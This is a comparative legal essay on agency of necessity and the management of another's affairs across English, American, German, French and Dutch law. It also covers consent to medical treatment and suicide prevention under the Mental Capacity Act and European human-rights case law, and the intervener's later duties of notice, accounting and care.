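In all of these cases, the seller already had the goods with the owner's agreement. The first of Thomson Reuters's four conditions is that somebody must have entrusted the agent with the property. The woman next door has never had charge of the house, so in England she probably can't bind its owner to a contract with the roofer, even if rain is coming through the ceiling and his phone is off.

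Hunter explains the restriction through consent. He argues that agency belongs to the law of contract, so an agent needs some agreement with the principal, and a stranger has none. He quotes the textbook writer Powell's complaint about courts that stretch the doctrine further: "There may be a necessity, but there is no agency." In *Jebara v Ottoman Bank* (1927), Scrutton LJ resisted McCardie J's wish to expand the doctrine and drew a more practical distinction. He found it easier to accept an emergency power for an existing agent who faced an event the contract didn't cover. He thought the position of someone who finds a stray animal or a perishable object was quite different.

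Vollans is less strict, saying that courts usually look for an earlier relationship but that the doctrine doesn't depend on one. Hunter himself says courts have treated finders and people left holding goods against their will as agents of necessity, but the cases he cites don't support this. For unwilling holders he cites *Sachs v Miklos*, where the holder who sold the goods lost. For finders he cites a 1776 case about a lost pointer dog, in which, on Marasinghe's account, the court awarded the dog to its owner.

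Consent can't fully explain why the English rule excludes strangers, because the cargo owners hadn't appointed the ship's master either. Aitken quotes an 1882 judgment which denied that the master's power to pledge their goods came merely from a contract to look after them. A better reason is that a cargo owner at least chooses to put his goods on a ship and can find out beforehand who will have charge of them, whereas a homeowner doesn't choose which passer-by will think the roof needs replacing. This reason is weaker when the outsider is a close neighbour and the repair is obvious, but the English rule makes no exception even then.

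In English law, however, a person who signs for somebody else normally promises, in effect, that she has authority to do so. If she doesn't, the other party can claim what he lost by relying on that promise, even if she honestly believed she had authority. So she may have to pay the roofer herself, unless the owner ratifies the order or the roofer knew she had no authority. Under Bowen LJ's rule about unrequested help, she then can't recover the money from the owner.

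### What the telephone changed

Aitken notes that even before the telephone, a ship's master lost his emergency power if he had a chance to get instructions and didn't take it. In 1726 a court refused to let a master pledge his ship in England before the voyage began, presumably because the owners were close enough to arrange a loan themselves.

A claim of agency of necessity can fail if the agent could easily have contacted the principal. In *Gwilliam v Twist* (1895), a policeman stopped a London omnibus because the driver seemed drunk. The driver and conductor let a bystander drive it home, and he injured someone on the way. The injured man sued the company, arguing that its employees had authority to hire a replacement in an emergency. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the company's yard was only about a quarter of a mile away and somebody could have gone there to ask.

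Once there were telegraphs and telephones, the same reasoning applied to people on other continents. The clearest example is a shipping case, the 1990 Court of Appeal decision that also collected the older judgments on ships' masters. A ship had run aground in an Argentine river, and her master signed a contract with salvors on behalf of both the shipowners and the cargo owners. The cargo owners refused to pay, arguing that the master could have asked them first. The court held that he had no general authority to sign for them. He could do so only as an agent of necessity, and so only if it wasn't reasonably practicable to get their instructions.

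This rule is awkward for a master whose ship is on a sandbank with the tide falling. A large container ship can carry goods for thousands of owners. Each may be reachable by telephone, but nobody could collect all their answers in an afternoon, and a court would have to decide whether "practicable" means reaching each owner or reaching all of them in time. The 1989 Salvage Convention, which Parliament later made part of British law, avoids the problem by giving the master authority to make salvage contracts for the cargo owners, whether or not he could have reached them.

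Vollans thinks the main obstacle to agency of necessity is the strict test for whether the agent needed to act at all, rather than the ease of telephoning the principal. The cases about goods on land partly support him. Better communications would have made no difference to the woman with the furniture, who had nothing urgent to ask about, and the war had cut the fur dealers off from a customer they could otherwise have telegraphed. But the cases of the tomatoes and the omnibus show that an agent with a respectable case for acting can still lose for failing to ask first. Faster communication also makes necessity harder to prove, because an agent can safely wait for a reply in more situations. The doctrine is left with emergencies too short for a phone call, and with principals who are unconscious, in prison or behind enemy lines.

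### Whether it is one doctrine

English lawyers have long doubted that agency of necessity is a single doctrine. Vollans quotes a judge who in 1952 called it "this strange notion of an agency of necessity". Until 1970 it also let some wives living apart from their husbands buy household necessities on the husband's credit. That rule mainly served to make husbands support their wives, and it had little in common with cases such as the sale of butter during a strike.

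*Goff & Jones*, the leading English textbook on unjust enrichment, goes further and suggests that the cases courts have decided as agency of necessity "are now best understood in other ways". Lord Sumption reported this doubt in the Supreme Court's 2012 judgment without quite adopting it. But he did exclude from the doctrine claims like that of the Manila salvors, where someone who has looked after goods at his own expense wants only to be reimbursed. Lord Simon took the same view in the salvors' case, *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)*, reasoning that the law of bailment would often settle such disputes.

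Once courts set those cases aside, the doctrine is narrower and easier to state, since it concerns only whether an agent's sale or contract binds the principal. Critics can still say that this is just a question of how far an existing agent's authority extends in an emergency. That fits a railway company with a cargo of butter reasonably well, but not the ship's master, because the cargo owners had given him no authority to extend.

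The narrower definition also separates agency of necessity from negotiorum gestio. Marasinghe calls agency of necessity the English law closest to the civil-law doctrine, but nearly all the cases he collects are about repayment, for burying the dead or feeding a lost animal. In *Negotiorum Gestio*, Sheehan argues that English law gives an intervener a claim for her expenses and losses, and a defence if the owner sues her for an intentional wrong such as trespass. Sheehan does not list a power to make contracts for the owner. So even if Sheehan is right that English law has its own negotiorum gestio, it does not help the woman next door against the roofer, though she might recover the price of the tarpaulin and would have a defence to the complaint about the gate.

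### Instructions that did not foresee the emergency

Suppose the owner had hired a property manager before he left and told her to spend no more than £500 on repairs without asking him. The storm comes, he doesn't answer, and a temporary roof costs £900. Unlike a stranger, she has instructions, but he gave them with minor repairs in mind, such as fixing dripping taps.

English courts have not always accepted that an emergency gives an agent power to bind the principal. In *Hawtayne v Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine had fallen behind with the miners' wages, and they had obtained warrants to seize the mine's equipment. He borrowed money from a bank to pay them. The bank sued one of the mine's owners and lost. Parke B knew of no rule that gave every agent power to borrow in an emergency, and he confined such a power to ships' masters and to people who honour a bill of exchange for somebody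 else. The loan may well have saved the equipment, but the manager had no authority to make the owners liable for the debt.

American law starts from the agent's existing authority. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) is a summary of US common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 47 applies when something unforeseen happens after the principal has authorised the agent, the authorisation doesn't provide for it, and the agent can't practicably reach the principal. The agent then has authority to do what she reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in her charge. The principal can exclude the rule by agreement.

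The manager's power to order the temporary roof depends on whether the £500 limit "makes provision" for a storm. If the owner meant it as a ceiling on any bill, whatever happened, section 47 doesn't authorise her to exceed it, because he has already decided how much he is willing to risk. If he was thinking only of routine maintenance, the limit doesn't cover the storm and she can order the roof. The section has no rule for choosing between these readings when the owner simply wrote down a number. A court will probably ask why he set the limit, and he more likely wanted to prevent needless spending than to save £400 by letting his bedrooms flood.

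Section 665 of the BGB allows a person carrying out a mandate to depart from her instructions if she may assume that the principal would approve if he knew the facts. She must first tell him and wait for his decision "unless postponement entails danger" (LawEuro's translation, *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*). The rule covers unpaid mandates, and section 675 extends it to paid managers.

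The German rule covers more situations than section 47 because it requires neither an emergency nor a threatened loss. If the owner told the manager to use a particular builder and the builder has retired, she can propose another, but she has to wait for the owner's answer if delay poses no danger. The German rule also follows the principal's wishes more closely. An American agent has to believe that her act is necessary, while a German agent has to have reason to assume that this particular principal would agree to it. If an owner has often said that he would rather lose the house than borrow money to repair it, a German agent could not assume that he would agree to a loan, even one that a sensible person would think necessary.

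The two sections also differ in how they affect the roofer. Section 47 concerns the agent's authority, so a contract she makes within that authority binds the principal. Section 665 concerns only her duties to the principal. Under German law, her power to represent him towards outsiders is a separate matter and depends on the authority he gave her for that purpose. If he gave her a general written authority and told her privately about the €500 limit, a €900 contract normally binds him even if she had no excuse for exceeding the limit. But if the authority itself stopped at €500, section 665 can excuse her for ordering the roof, but it does not bind him to the contract.

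### Whether a civil-law intervener can sign for the owner

Civil-law countries disagree about whether an intervener without any mandate can represent the owner. France comes close to allowing it. Under article 1301-2 of its Civil Code, an owner whose affair has been usefully managed must perform the commitments the manager made in his interest. Before the 2016 reform, the code distinguished between commitments the manager made in the owner's name, which he had to perform, and those she made in her own name, for which he had to indemnify her. The new wording merges the two, which leaves more doubt about when the roofer can demand payment directly from the owner.

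The Dutch Civil Code is more direct. Article 6:201 gives an intervener power to act in the owner's name as far as this properly serves his interests. Article V.–3:106 of the DCFR similarly lets her represent him where others could reasonably expect the transaction to benefit him. It also protects the recipient of a one-sided act, such as notice to end a contract. If the woman next door cancels the owner's alarm service because the water has wrecked the system, her notice has no effect if the alarm company promptly rejects it. The company never agreed to deal with her, so it shouldn't have to work out whether she was entitled to act.

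German law does not give her this power. Even if her intervention meets every condition for reimbursement, the order she signed in the owner's name doesn't bind him unless he ratifies it. Under section 177 of the BGB, the contract remains pending until he decides. The roofer can ask him to decide, and if he doesn't reply within two weeks of that request, his silence counts as a refusal.

If the owner refuses, the roofer can claim against the woman under section 179. If she knew she had no authority, he can either hold her to the contract or claim damages. If she didn't know, he can recover only the loss he suffered by trusting her. He gets nothing if he knew or should have known that she had no authority, which may be the case if she introduced herself as the neighbour and he didn't ask whether she could act for the owner.

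The owner may end up paying under either system, but the systems differ in who bears the risk of delay and insolvency. In the Netherlands, the roofer can claim directly from the owner, who has a house worth repairing. In Germany, the roofer has to rely on the neighbour, who may have no money. She in turn has to rely on her claim against the owner, who must relieve her of the bill as one of her expenses if her intervention was justified under section 683.

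The German solution protects the owner from having to deal with a builder chosen by a stranger, at a price he never discussed, and lets him take over the contract if he likes it. This is sensible when the roofer could just as easily have asked the neighbour to order in her own name. It works less well for a large repair, which a neighbour may be unable to pay for and a builder may be unwilling to start on her promise alone. For such repairs, the Dutch and DCFR rules could get the roof mended sooner, but only if the builder is confident that a court will later agree that the work served the owner's interests, which he can check no better than the buyer of a stranded cargo of fruit can.

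## Acting on a person who cannot consent

Suppose the owner is at home, and the woman next door, coming round about the roof, sees him through the window lying unconscious at the foot of the stairs. Under English law she probably couldn't order a new roof in his name. But she may go in and turn him on his side, even if she has no earlier relationship with him, and a hospital may operate on him that evening, although he has agreed to none of this.

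Without a justification, she and the surgeon would both commit battery, the wrong of touching someone without consent. Battery requires neither harm nor hostility. A surgeon can commit it by performing a skilful operation that helps the patient, and Lord Goff thought even an over-friendly slap on the back could qualify. He said so in the House of Lords' decision in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), known as *Re F*, the leading English case on helping people who can't consent.

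### Nobody to consent for F

F was a 36-year-old woman who lived in a mental hospital and had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient. She could not have coped with a pregnancy or understood what was happening to her, and there were serious objections to every ordinary method of contraception. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, nobody disputed that sterilisation was in her best interests.

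Nobody could consent for her. Judges had once exercised the Crown's power to protect adults of unsound mind, but that power ended in 1960, when a new Mental Health Act came into force and the Crown revoked the judges' warrant. Counsel for the Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own cases, therefore argued that nobody could lawfully treat an adult who could not consent at all. Lord Goff pointed out that this would also outlaw treating anyone knocked unconscious in an accident.

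He rejected two simpler justifications for treating such patients. One was that they had impliedly consented, as people in a crowd supposedly consent to jostling. He found that artificial, especially for people who can't consent to anything. The other was that medical care fell within the exception for the ordinary contact of everyday life, as the Court of Appeal had treated it in an earlier case. But that exception applies to everybody, so it would have allowed doctors to treat competent patients without asking them.

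### Three kinds of necessity

Lord Goff turned instead to necessity, which the common law already accepted in two groups of cases. Public necessity covers someone who interferes with another person's property for the good of the community, as when Londoners pulled down houses to stop the Great Fire of 1666. Private necessity covers someone who does so to save himself or his own property, for instance by going onto a neighbour's land to keep a fire from spreading to his own.

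Lord Goff identified a third group, in which the intervener acts for the good of the very person she interferes with. If she drags a man out of the path of a car, she commits no wrong. He found examples scattered through the law reports, some about property and business affairs, and he treated agency of necessity as the version for people who already have a relationship. From those commercial cases he took two requirements:

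1. There must be a need to act when it isn't practicable to communicate with the person.
2. The intervener must do what a reasonable person would do in all the circumstances, acting in that person's best interests.

Lord Goff did not adopt the requirement of an earlier relationship. A stranger who runs to help an injured man is covered because "it is the necessity itself which provides the justification". His wording also extends to property, so it gives the woman next door a defence for forcing the side gate in the storm, although the House of Lords did not have to decide that point. He expressly set aside whether an intervener can recover the money she spent.

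Even when both requirements are met, two things can make an intervention officious and therefore unlawful. One is that a more appropriate person is available and willing to act. Lord Goff gave the example of a railway accident, where passengers and bystanders may pull people from the wreckage and a surgeon may amputate an unconscious man's leg to free him. If the surgeon is there and ready to operate, a bystander who amputates the leg instead has no defence.

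The other is that the intervention goes against the person's known wishes, "to the extent that he is capable of rationally forming such a wish". This gives his wishes less weight than the German test of real or presumed will. Lord Goff started from what a reasonable person would do and mentioned the patient's own wishes only as a possible bar to intervention. This test would do little to help a man who had always disliked hospitals but never refused to go to one.

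### Necessity without an emergency

Lord Goff said that the principle is "one of necessity, not of emergency". An emergency often creates the need to act without asking, but a long absence can too, and he cited the Roman doctrine of negotiorum gestio as an example. He also gave the example of an elderly man whom a stroke has left unable to speak or move. Someone still has to wash him and put him to bed after the emergency has passed, and the nurse or neighbour who does so commits no wrong by touching him.

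How much the intervener may do depends on how long the person will be unable to decide. A surgeon who operates on someone temporarily unconscious after an accident should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes and can make the longer-term decisions himself. There is no point in waiting for the stroke victim or F to decide, so the permission extends to routine dentistry and everything else that a person in that condition needs.

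Lord Goff left open what a surgeon may do on discovering a second problem during an operation, but the two Canadian decisions he cited both fit the rule about waiting. In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia removed a diseased testicle, and the court excused him because leaving it would have endangered the patient. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean tied the woman's tubes because he thought another pregnancy would be dangerous. He lost because she could have made that decision herself after waking.

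The judges in *Re F* disagreed about how to measure best interests. The House of Lords used the ordinary test for medical negligence, which a doctor passes if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what he did. The Court of Appeal had wanted a stricter test. Neill LJ would have asked whether most experts in the field would think it unreasonable not to offer the operation. Lord Brandon replied that a stricter test would deprive patients like F of treatment that other people can consent to. That is a fair concern, but the negligence test was designed to identify incompetent doctors. If one responsible group of doctors would sterilise F and another would leave her alone, both choices pass, so a court can't use the test to decide which is better for her.

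### Who should decide the gravest cases

Lord Brandon thought that the lawfulness of treatment could not depend on a judge's approval, because medical care for these patients would otherwise "grind to a halt". But he thought that doctors should, as a matter of good practice, ask a court to declare a sterilisation lawful beforehand, because the operation is usually irreversible and takes away a fundamental right, and someone might propose it for bad reasons. An operation without a declaration would still be lawful if it was in the woman's best interests.

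Lord Griffiths wanted to go further and make it unlawful to sterilise a woman who couldn't consent, for reasons other than disease, without the High Court's approval. He was uneasy about leaving the decision to the people who look after her, "with only the expectation" that they would think to ask the court. In an earlier case, a well-qualified doctor and a caring mother had both wanted to sterilise a girl, and the court found that she didn't need it. Lord Griffiths admitted that he would be making new law, which his colleagues thought they had no power to do. He accepted their procedure as second best.

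His policy argument was stronger. Requiring approval for one rare operation would not have halted medical care, and a voluntary check works worst for carers who are sure they are right, because they see no reason to ask.

Later practice moved towards his position. In the High Court's *An NHS Trust v D* (2003), about ending the pregnancy of an eighteen-year-old with severe schizophrenia, Coleridge J held that doctors need not apply to a court if her capacity and best interests are beyond doubt. They should apply if there is any doubt, for example because the doctors disagree, her close family objects, or she may recover in time to decide for herself. Doctors must now apply before sterilising a patient who cannot consent if the purpose is purely contraceptive, according to *Medical Treatment*, a guide by the London barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn.

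### A refusal made in advance

In June 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, unconscious and bleeding heavily, to a small hospital in northern Ontario after a car crash that had killed her husband. A nurse found a card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness, asked that nobody give her blood "under any circumstances", and added that she fully realised the implications. She had signed the card, but it was undated and unwitnessed. Dr Shulman, who was on duty, knew about the card but transfused her anyway when her condition got worse. Mrs Malette's daughter arrived about three hours later and told him to stop, but he refused. Mrs Malette recovered well and sued him.

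In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award for battery against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious patient after reading her card refusing it. The trial judge had found no negligence and thought the doctor might well have saved her life. Robins JA, who gave the appeal judgment, explained that in an emergency a doctor may treat an unconscious stranger on the assumption that she would consent, because a reasonable person would want help and nothing suggests that this patient wouldn't. Dr Shulman could no longer assume this once he had read the card, though he would have been entitled to give blood without it.

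Dr Shulman mainly argued that a refusal should count only if the patient has heard the risks from a doctor, which Mrs Malette could not have done while unconscious. But she had written the card for occasions when no doctor could advise her. If the argument were right, nobody could refuse emergency treatment in advance.

He also thought she might have changed her religion since signing the card, or signed it under pressure from her family. Robins JA accepted that a doctor may disregard a card if he has reason to believe that it doesn't represent the patient's wishes, but found no evidence of either possibility. Anyone could raise the same doubts about any card. This seems right, although it is hard on a doctor who has a few minutes to decide and can't check anything.

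The European Court of Human Rights has been readier to let doctors act on doubts about a patient's refusal, provided they try to resolve them. *Pindo Mulla v Spain* (2024) concerned another Jehovah's Witness, who had refused blood in two formal documents and on a hospital form. While an ambulance was taking her to a second hospital, in Madrid, doctors there telephoned a judge. Without knowing her name or precise wishes, the judge authorised any treatment needed to save her life. She was awake when she reached the operating theatre, but nobody told her about the order, and she believed she would be treated without blood. The court found a violation of her right to private life because, according to its summary, the judge had lacked essential information about her recorded wishes (*Judgment concerning Spain*, 2024).

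The legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy quotes the court's general rule in full in *The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights*. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt a refusal in an emergency, doctors must make reasonable efforts to settle the doubt. If they still can't establish that the patient really refuses, they should save her life. In this case, the obvious way to try to settle the doubt would have been to ask the patient.

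European countries vary widely in how far they let people refuse treatment in advance. The full judgment, on the legal site lagen.nu, includes a survey of 39 other states. Seventeen, including Germany and the United Kingdom, formally recognise advance directives. Seven have no detailed rules but respect clear refusals, and fifteen have no specific provisions. In Denmark, a refusal of blood is binding only if a doctor has explained the consequences in the patient's current medical situation, which is close to what Dr Shulman argued for.

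### The rule in statute

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* turned most of this into legislation for England and Wales. It presumes that people can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision.

Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects someone who carries out an act of care or treatment for a person who lacks capacity. She must first take reasonable steps to establish whether he lacks capacity, and then reasonably believe that he does and that the act is in his best interests. If so, she is in the same legal position as if he had been able to consent and had done so. A reasonable mistake about his capacity doesn't make her liable, but she can still be liable for carelessness in the act itself.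 The section gives her a defence if somebody later challenges what she did. In *G v E (Deputyship and Litigation Friend)*, a 2010 decision, Baker J stressed that it doesn't give anyone a general authority to act for another person.

The Act gives the person's own outlook more weight than Lord Goff did. Under section 4, she must consider his past and present wishes, his beliefs and values, and whether he is likely to regain capacity. She must involve him as far as she reasonably can, and take account of his carers' views if it is practicable and appropriate to consult them. So the man who always disliked hospitals has a stronger position under the Act, even if he never refused to go to one. Section 6 adds two conditions for restraint. She must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to him, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

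The defence failed in the Court of Appeal case *ZH v The Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2013). ZH was sixteen, severely autistic and unable to speak. On a school visit to a swimming pool, he became fixated by the water and stood at the edge for about forty minutes. His carer stayed a few feet back to avoid crowding him. The pool manager called the police, and two officers arrived. One spoke briefly to the carer, and the other walked up to ZH and touched him gently on the back. ZH jumped in. Lifeguards and police pulled him out, and as many as seven officers held him down before they put him, soaked and handcuffed, in the cage of a police van.

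The trial judge awarded him £28,250, and the police lost their appeal. The officers had meant to protect him, but they could have asked the carer, who would have told them that touching ZH was the most likely way to make him jump. The police complained that the ruling made emergency policing impossible. The judges answered that the Act requires only what is reasonable and practicable. Officers in a real emergency may have no time to consult anyone, they said, but these officers had created the emergency themselves.

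The trial judge also ruled that the common-law defence of necessity does not apply where the Act does (39 Essex Chambers, *ZH v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis*). This matters because the Act requires a much more thorough search for alternatives than the common law might have done. Series (2012) makes this point in *Police manhandled autistic boy at swimming pool* about the officers, who had heard of the Act but relied on the common law. She also notes cases in which judges did not find that the Act had displaced the common law.

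Sections 24 to 26 let an adult with capacity refuse a specified treatment in advance, for a time when he no longer has capacity. To cover life-sustaining treatment, the refusal must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Mrs Malette's card had no witness, so it would not have bound an English doctor under these sections, but he would still have had to consider it as evidence of her wishes.

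The Act also treats a doctor's uncertainty differently from how the Ontario judges did. A doctor who treats a patient despite a refusal is liable only if he is satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, while one who withholds treatment is not liable if he reasonably believes that one exists. Dr Shulman honestly doubted the card, so he would have had a better chance of avoiding liability in England even if a witness had signed it.

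### Stopping a suicide

Robins JA said that there was no element of suicide in Mrs Malette's case. She wanted to live, but without a blood transfusion. A rescuer who stops a man from killing himself seems clearly to act against his known wishes, and whether the rescuer may intervene depends on whether the law has to respect those wishes.

Suicide has not been a crime in England since 1961, so the rescuer can't justify restraining someone on the ground that she is preventing a crime. English courts also accept that a person can have the capacity to end his own life, and if he does, holding him back is on the face of it a battery. But she usually can't know whether he has capacity, and section 5 requires only a reasonable belief after reasonable steps to find out. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity and suicide* argues that when events move fast and a life is at stake, the threshold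 for concluding that someone lacks capacity is low, but that professionals must be willing to reconsider as they get more time. The same reasoning should protect a neighbour at least as well, since she knows less than a professional and has less time.

The common law doesn't oblige a stranger to intervene, but public authorities can have a duty to do so under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both Germany and the United Kingdom. In *Haas v Switzerland* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights recognised that people who can decide freely have a right to decide how and when to die. It also held that the state must prevent a suicide if the person has not decided freely and with full understanding. In 2013 the court found against Ukraine because doctors had accepted a dying man's refusals of treatment at face value although he showed signs of mental disorder.

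German law used to leave much less room for the person's own decision. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code punishes people who fail to give reasonable help in an accident, and in 1954 the Bundesgerichtshof held that a suicide attempt generally counts as an accident. In 2019 the same court upheld the acquittals of two doctors who had not tried to save patients who had freely decided to die, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution protects a self-determined death. In both countries, then, the main issue is now whether the person decided freely.

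The German rules on managing another's affairs have not adapted as well. To recover her expenses, a rescuer has to explain why the man's refusal doesn't count. Section 679 of the BGB overrides a refusal only when he would otherwise neglect certain duties, and it is hard to name anyone to whom he owes a duty to stay alive. Some German writers have applied the section by analogy anyway. Others disregard the refusal because a person in such a crisis is usually not deciding freely. Since 2020 only the second argument looks safe, and it doesn't help a rescuer whose principal had decided freely.

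The best reason for letting people intervene is that wrongly holding back does more lasting harm than wrongly stepping in. If the woman next door stops a man who had decided freely, she has wronged him, but he can still make the decision again. Nobody can undo the mistake if she leaves alone a man who was ill or would have changed his mind the next day. Stopping the man temporarily also fits Lord Goff's rule that an intervener should do only what is needed until the person can decide.

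Critics can reply that a low threshold makes the capacity test circular. If a suicide attempt is enough to suggest incapacity, the presumption of capacity disappears when someone wants to rely on it. A psychiatrist who commented on the article asked what would ever count as weighing such a decision satisfactorily, and whether the test was just measuring risk. Rescue can also lead to detention and forced treatment. But an independent review of the Mental Health Act heard from distressed patients whom staff had turned away on the ground that they had capacity and it was their choice. Mental Capacity Law and Policy objects strongly to using a person's capacity against him when he is asking for help.

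The circularity objection is much stronger against keeping someone in hospital for weeks than against holding on to him until an ambulance comes. In the first few minutes nobody can assess him properly, so requiring an assessment first would in practice forbid rescue. After a week the doctors have had time to assess him, and if they still rely on the attempt alone as evidence that he lacks capacity, they are no longer applying a test of capacity.

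A written refusal makes the hospital's position harder. Sections 24 to 26 of the Mental Capacity Act make no exception for self-inflicted injuries, so a valid refusal of life-sustaining treatment can bind the doctors even after a suicide attempt. They may still have reason to doubt that the refusal is valid, for instance if the patient signed it during an earlier period of illness. Section 26 then lets them keep him alive while they ask a court to decide.

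## What the intervener owes after stepping in

By covering the hole with her tarpaulin, the woman next door has taken charge of part of another man's affairs, and civil codes give her duties that last until she has settled accounts with him. Most of these duties resemble those of someone who accepted a mandate. Article 1301 of the French Civil Code imposes on the intervener "all the obligations which he would have owed as an agent", in the translation on Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law.

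### Telling the owner and waiting for an answer

Section 681 of the BGB requires an intervener to notify the owner as soon as she reasonably can and, if delay poses no danger, to wait for his decision. She can therefore do urgent work before she reaches him, such as covering a leaking roof with a tarpaulin. But if the tarpaulin will hold for a fortnight, she shouldn't order a new roof the next morning, because he can decide about that himself. The DCFR similarly requires her to inform him as far as is possible and reasonable, and to seek his consent to anything further.

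Neither text sets a deadline for the owner to reply. If the owner stays silent, the intervener has to wait until waiting becomes dangerous and then use her own judgement again.

Under German law, an intervener who tells the owner nothing keeps any claim she has for expenses, but she must compensate him for any loss her silence caused. Suppose she pays for a roof repair that the owner's brother, a roofer, would have done for the price of the slates. If the owner would have called his brother had she contacted him, she is liable for the difference in price. If the owner would have told her to go ahead anyway, she has still breached her duty but owes him nothing for the breach.

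### Finishing what she started

While she works, she must do what the owner's interests require, taking into account his real or presumed will. If he has always told his neighbours that he wants to keep the original slates, she should stack the fallen ones in his garage, even if new ones would be cheaper. Under the DCFR, interveners must likewise follow the owner's likely wishes. The exception is when they are performing an urgent public duty that he has neglected, such as securing the chimney over the pavement, because he may not want it done.

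Under article 1301-1 of the French Civil Code, the intervener must carry on until the owner or his successor can take over. The Roman jurist Paul held much the same about an owner who dies. In Scott's translation, a man who began to manage Titius's business while Titius was alive should not stop when Titius dies. He must finish what he has begun and look after it, but he doesn't have to start anything new.

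The DCFR forbids an intervener to stop "without good reason". The German rules on managing another's affairs have no equivalent provision. They incorporate the duties to report, account and hand over from the law of mandate, but not section 672. Under that section, when a mandate ends with the principal's death, its holder must carry on while delay would be dangerous. A German intervener who stops repairing a roof and leaves it half open to the rain would probably still breach her general duty to act in the owner's interests.

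A passage from Ulpian suggests that a volunteer should be held to a job she could have refused because her help can discourage others from helping. A man managing another's affairs dealt with some matters and neglected the rest, and somebody else who noticed did not take charge of what he had left undone. Ulpian thought the manager liable for the neglected matters too, if a diligent man would have attended to them. A neighbour who sees a ladder against the wall may likewise assume that someone is dealing with the roof, and so do nothing about it.

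Ulpian did not blame the manager for failing to sue the owner's debtors, because the manager had no power to sue without a mandate. A neighbor who covers the owner's roof is also not obliged to weed the garden.

An intervener who delegates the work to someone else may have to answer for that person's conduct. Paul considered a case in which one man told another, Lucius Titius, to look after an absent person's business, and Titius did it badly. The man who gave the order had to transfer his claims against Titius to the absent person. He also had to make good the loss caused by Titius's negligence, because he had chosen Titius imprudently.

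### Accounting for the money

The intervener has to explain what she did and hand over what she received. Under the mandate rules that apply through section 681, she must answer the owner's questions along the way and give him an account when she has finished. If a salvage yard pays her £60 for the broken slates, the money is his. If she spends it on herself before handing it over, she owes him interest from the day she spent it.

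The Roman jurists were stricter about idle money. Paul required the intervener to pay over any interest he had collected, or could have collected, on the principal's money. Ulpian added that an intervener who owed the principal a debt was responsible for not having paid it. If the debt had carried no interest before, it now began to.

Paul also discusses an intervener who unknowingly buys something that belongs to the man whose affairs he is managing. Under Roman law, a buyer could become the owner of a thing by possessing it for long enough. If the intervener learned the truth before that period ended, he had to find someone to sue him for the thing in the absent man's name. By losing the case, he returned the property and could then claim on the seller's guarantee. Paul adds that arranging such a lawsuit against oneself was not fraud.

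### Why a meddler owes the same duties

Suppose a different neighbour finds the key under a flowerpot, lets the owner's house to festival visitors for £2,000 and leaves it spotless. The owner has suffered no damage, so a claim for damages would do little for him. He wants to know what happened and to receive the rent.

Jansen thinks the duties to account and hand over properly follow from deliberately entering someone else's affairs, whatever the motive. Labeo had already said that a man who meddles for his own profit deserves a lawsuit all the more. In Germany, section 687 of the BGB lets the owner hold a knowing meddler to an intervener's duties, and so claim the rent. The meddler would also have to pay for anything the visitors broke, even if he had chosen them carefully.

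This makes the owner's claims easier to establish than the intervener's, because he has to show only that somebody knowingly managed his affair.

Some twentieth-century German and French writers thought this untidy and wanted a single test for both sides' claims. As Jansen concedes, their theory had attractions. It resembled contract law, where each side's claims depend on the other's, and it clearly separated helpful interveners from wrongdoers. But under a single test the doctrine would not cover a meddler, so the owner would lose his right to an account from the person he most needs it from. In the case of the house let to festival visitors, the law of wrongs would not help the owner, because it compensates for loss and he has none. A claim for unjust enrichment might bring him a fair price for the use of his house, but perhaps not the extra that the visitors were willing to pay.

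Jansen says these gaps are why the theory "has not been accepted anywhere". That is a little too strong, since he also reports that the prevailing opinion in France long confined the doctrine to justified interventions. In 2012 he thought a French reform draft was returning to the older, broader approach, but the articles now in force hardly do so. Article 1301 still covers only useful management that the owner hasn't opposed. For other interveners, article 1301-5 provides only that the owner must pay for any benefit the owner received. On a literal reading, the festival landlord owes none of the duties in article 1301-1 if the owner had forbidden him to touch the house.

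The DCFR has the same weakness, because its duties apply only to an intervener who had a reasonable ground for acting or whose act the owner later approved. Other branches of the law would cover most meddlers, but they are not designed to make anyone produce accounts.

The single-test theory has a point about the duty to carry on. If the owner orders the woman next door off his roof, she should make it safe and get off. It would be absurd to require her to finish work she had no right to start. That is a good reason to limit her duty to carry on, but it doesn't excuse her from returning his £60.

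Jansen suggests that gross negligence might be enough to trigger these duties, even if the intervener did not know that the affair was someone else's. For example, a man might rebuild your wall, believing it to be his own, while the boundary plan lies unread in his desk. German law does not go that far, since section 687 excludes anyone who believed that the affair was his own, however careless the belief. Under section 682, an intervener who lacks full capacity to make contracts, such as a child, is liable only in tort and for what he has gained. Roman law similarly limited a claim against a ward to the amount by which he had become richer.

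### How careful she has to be

The intervener must usually take ordinary care. Pomponius held a man who managed an absent person's business liable for negligence as well as fraud. The French code now requires the care of a reasonable person. The older text, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), required the care of a "bon père de famille", a good head of the household.

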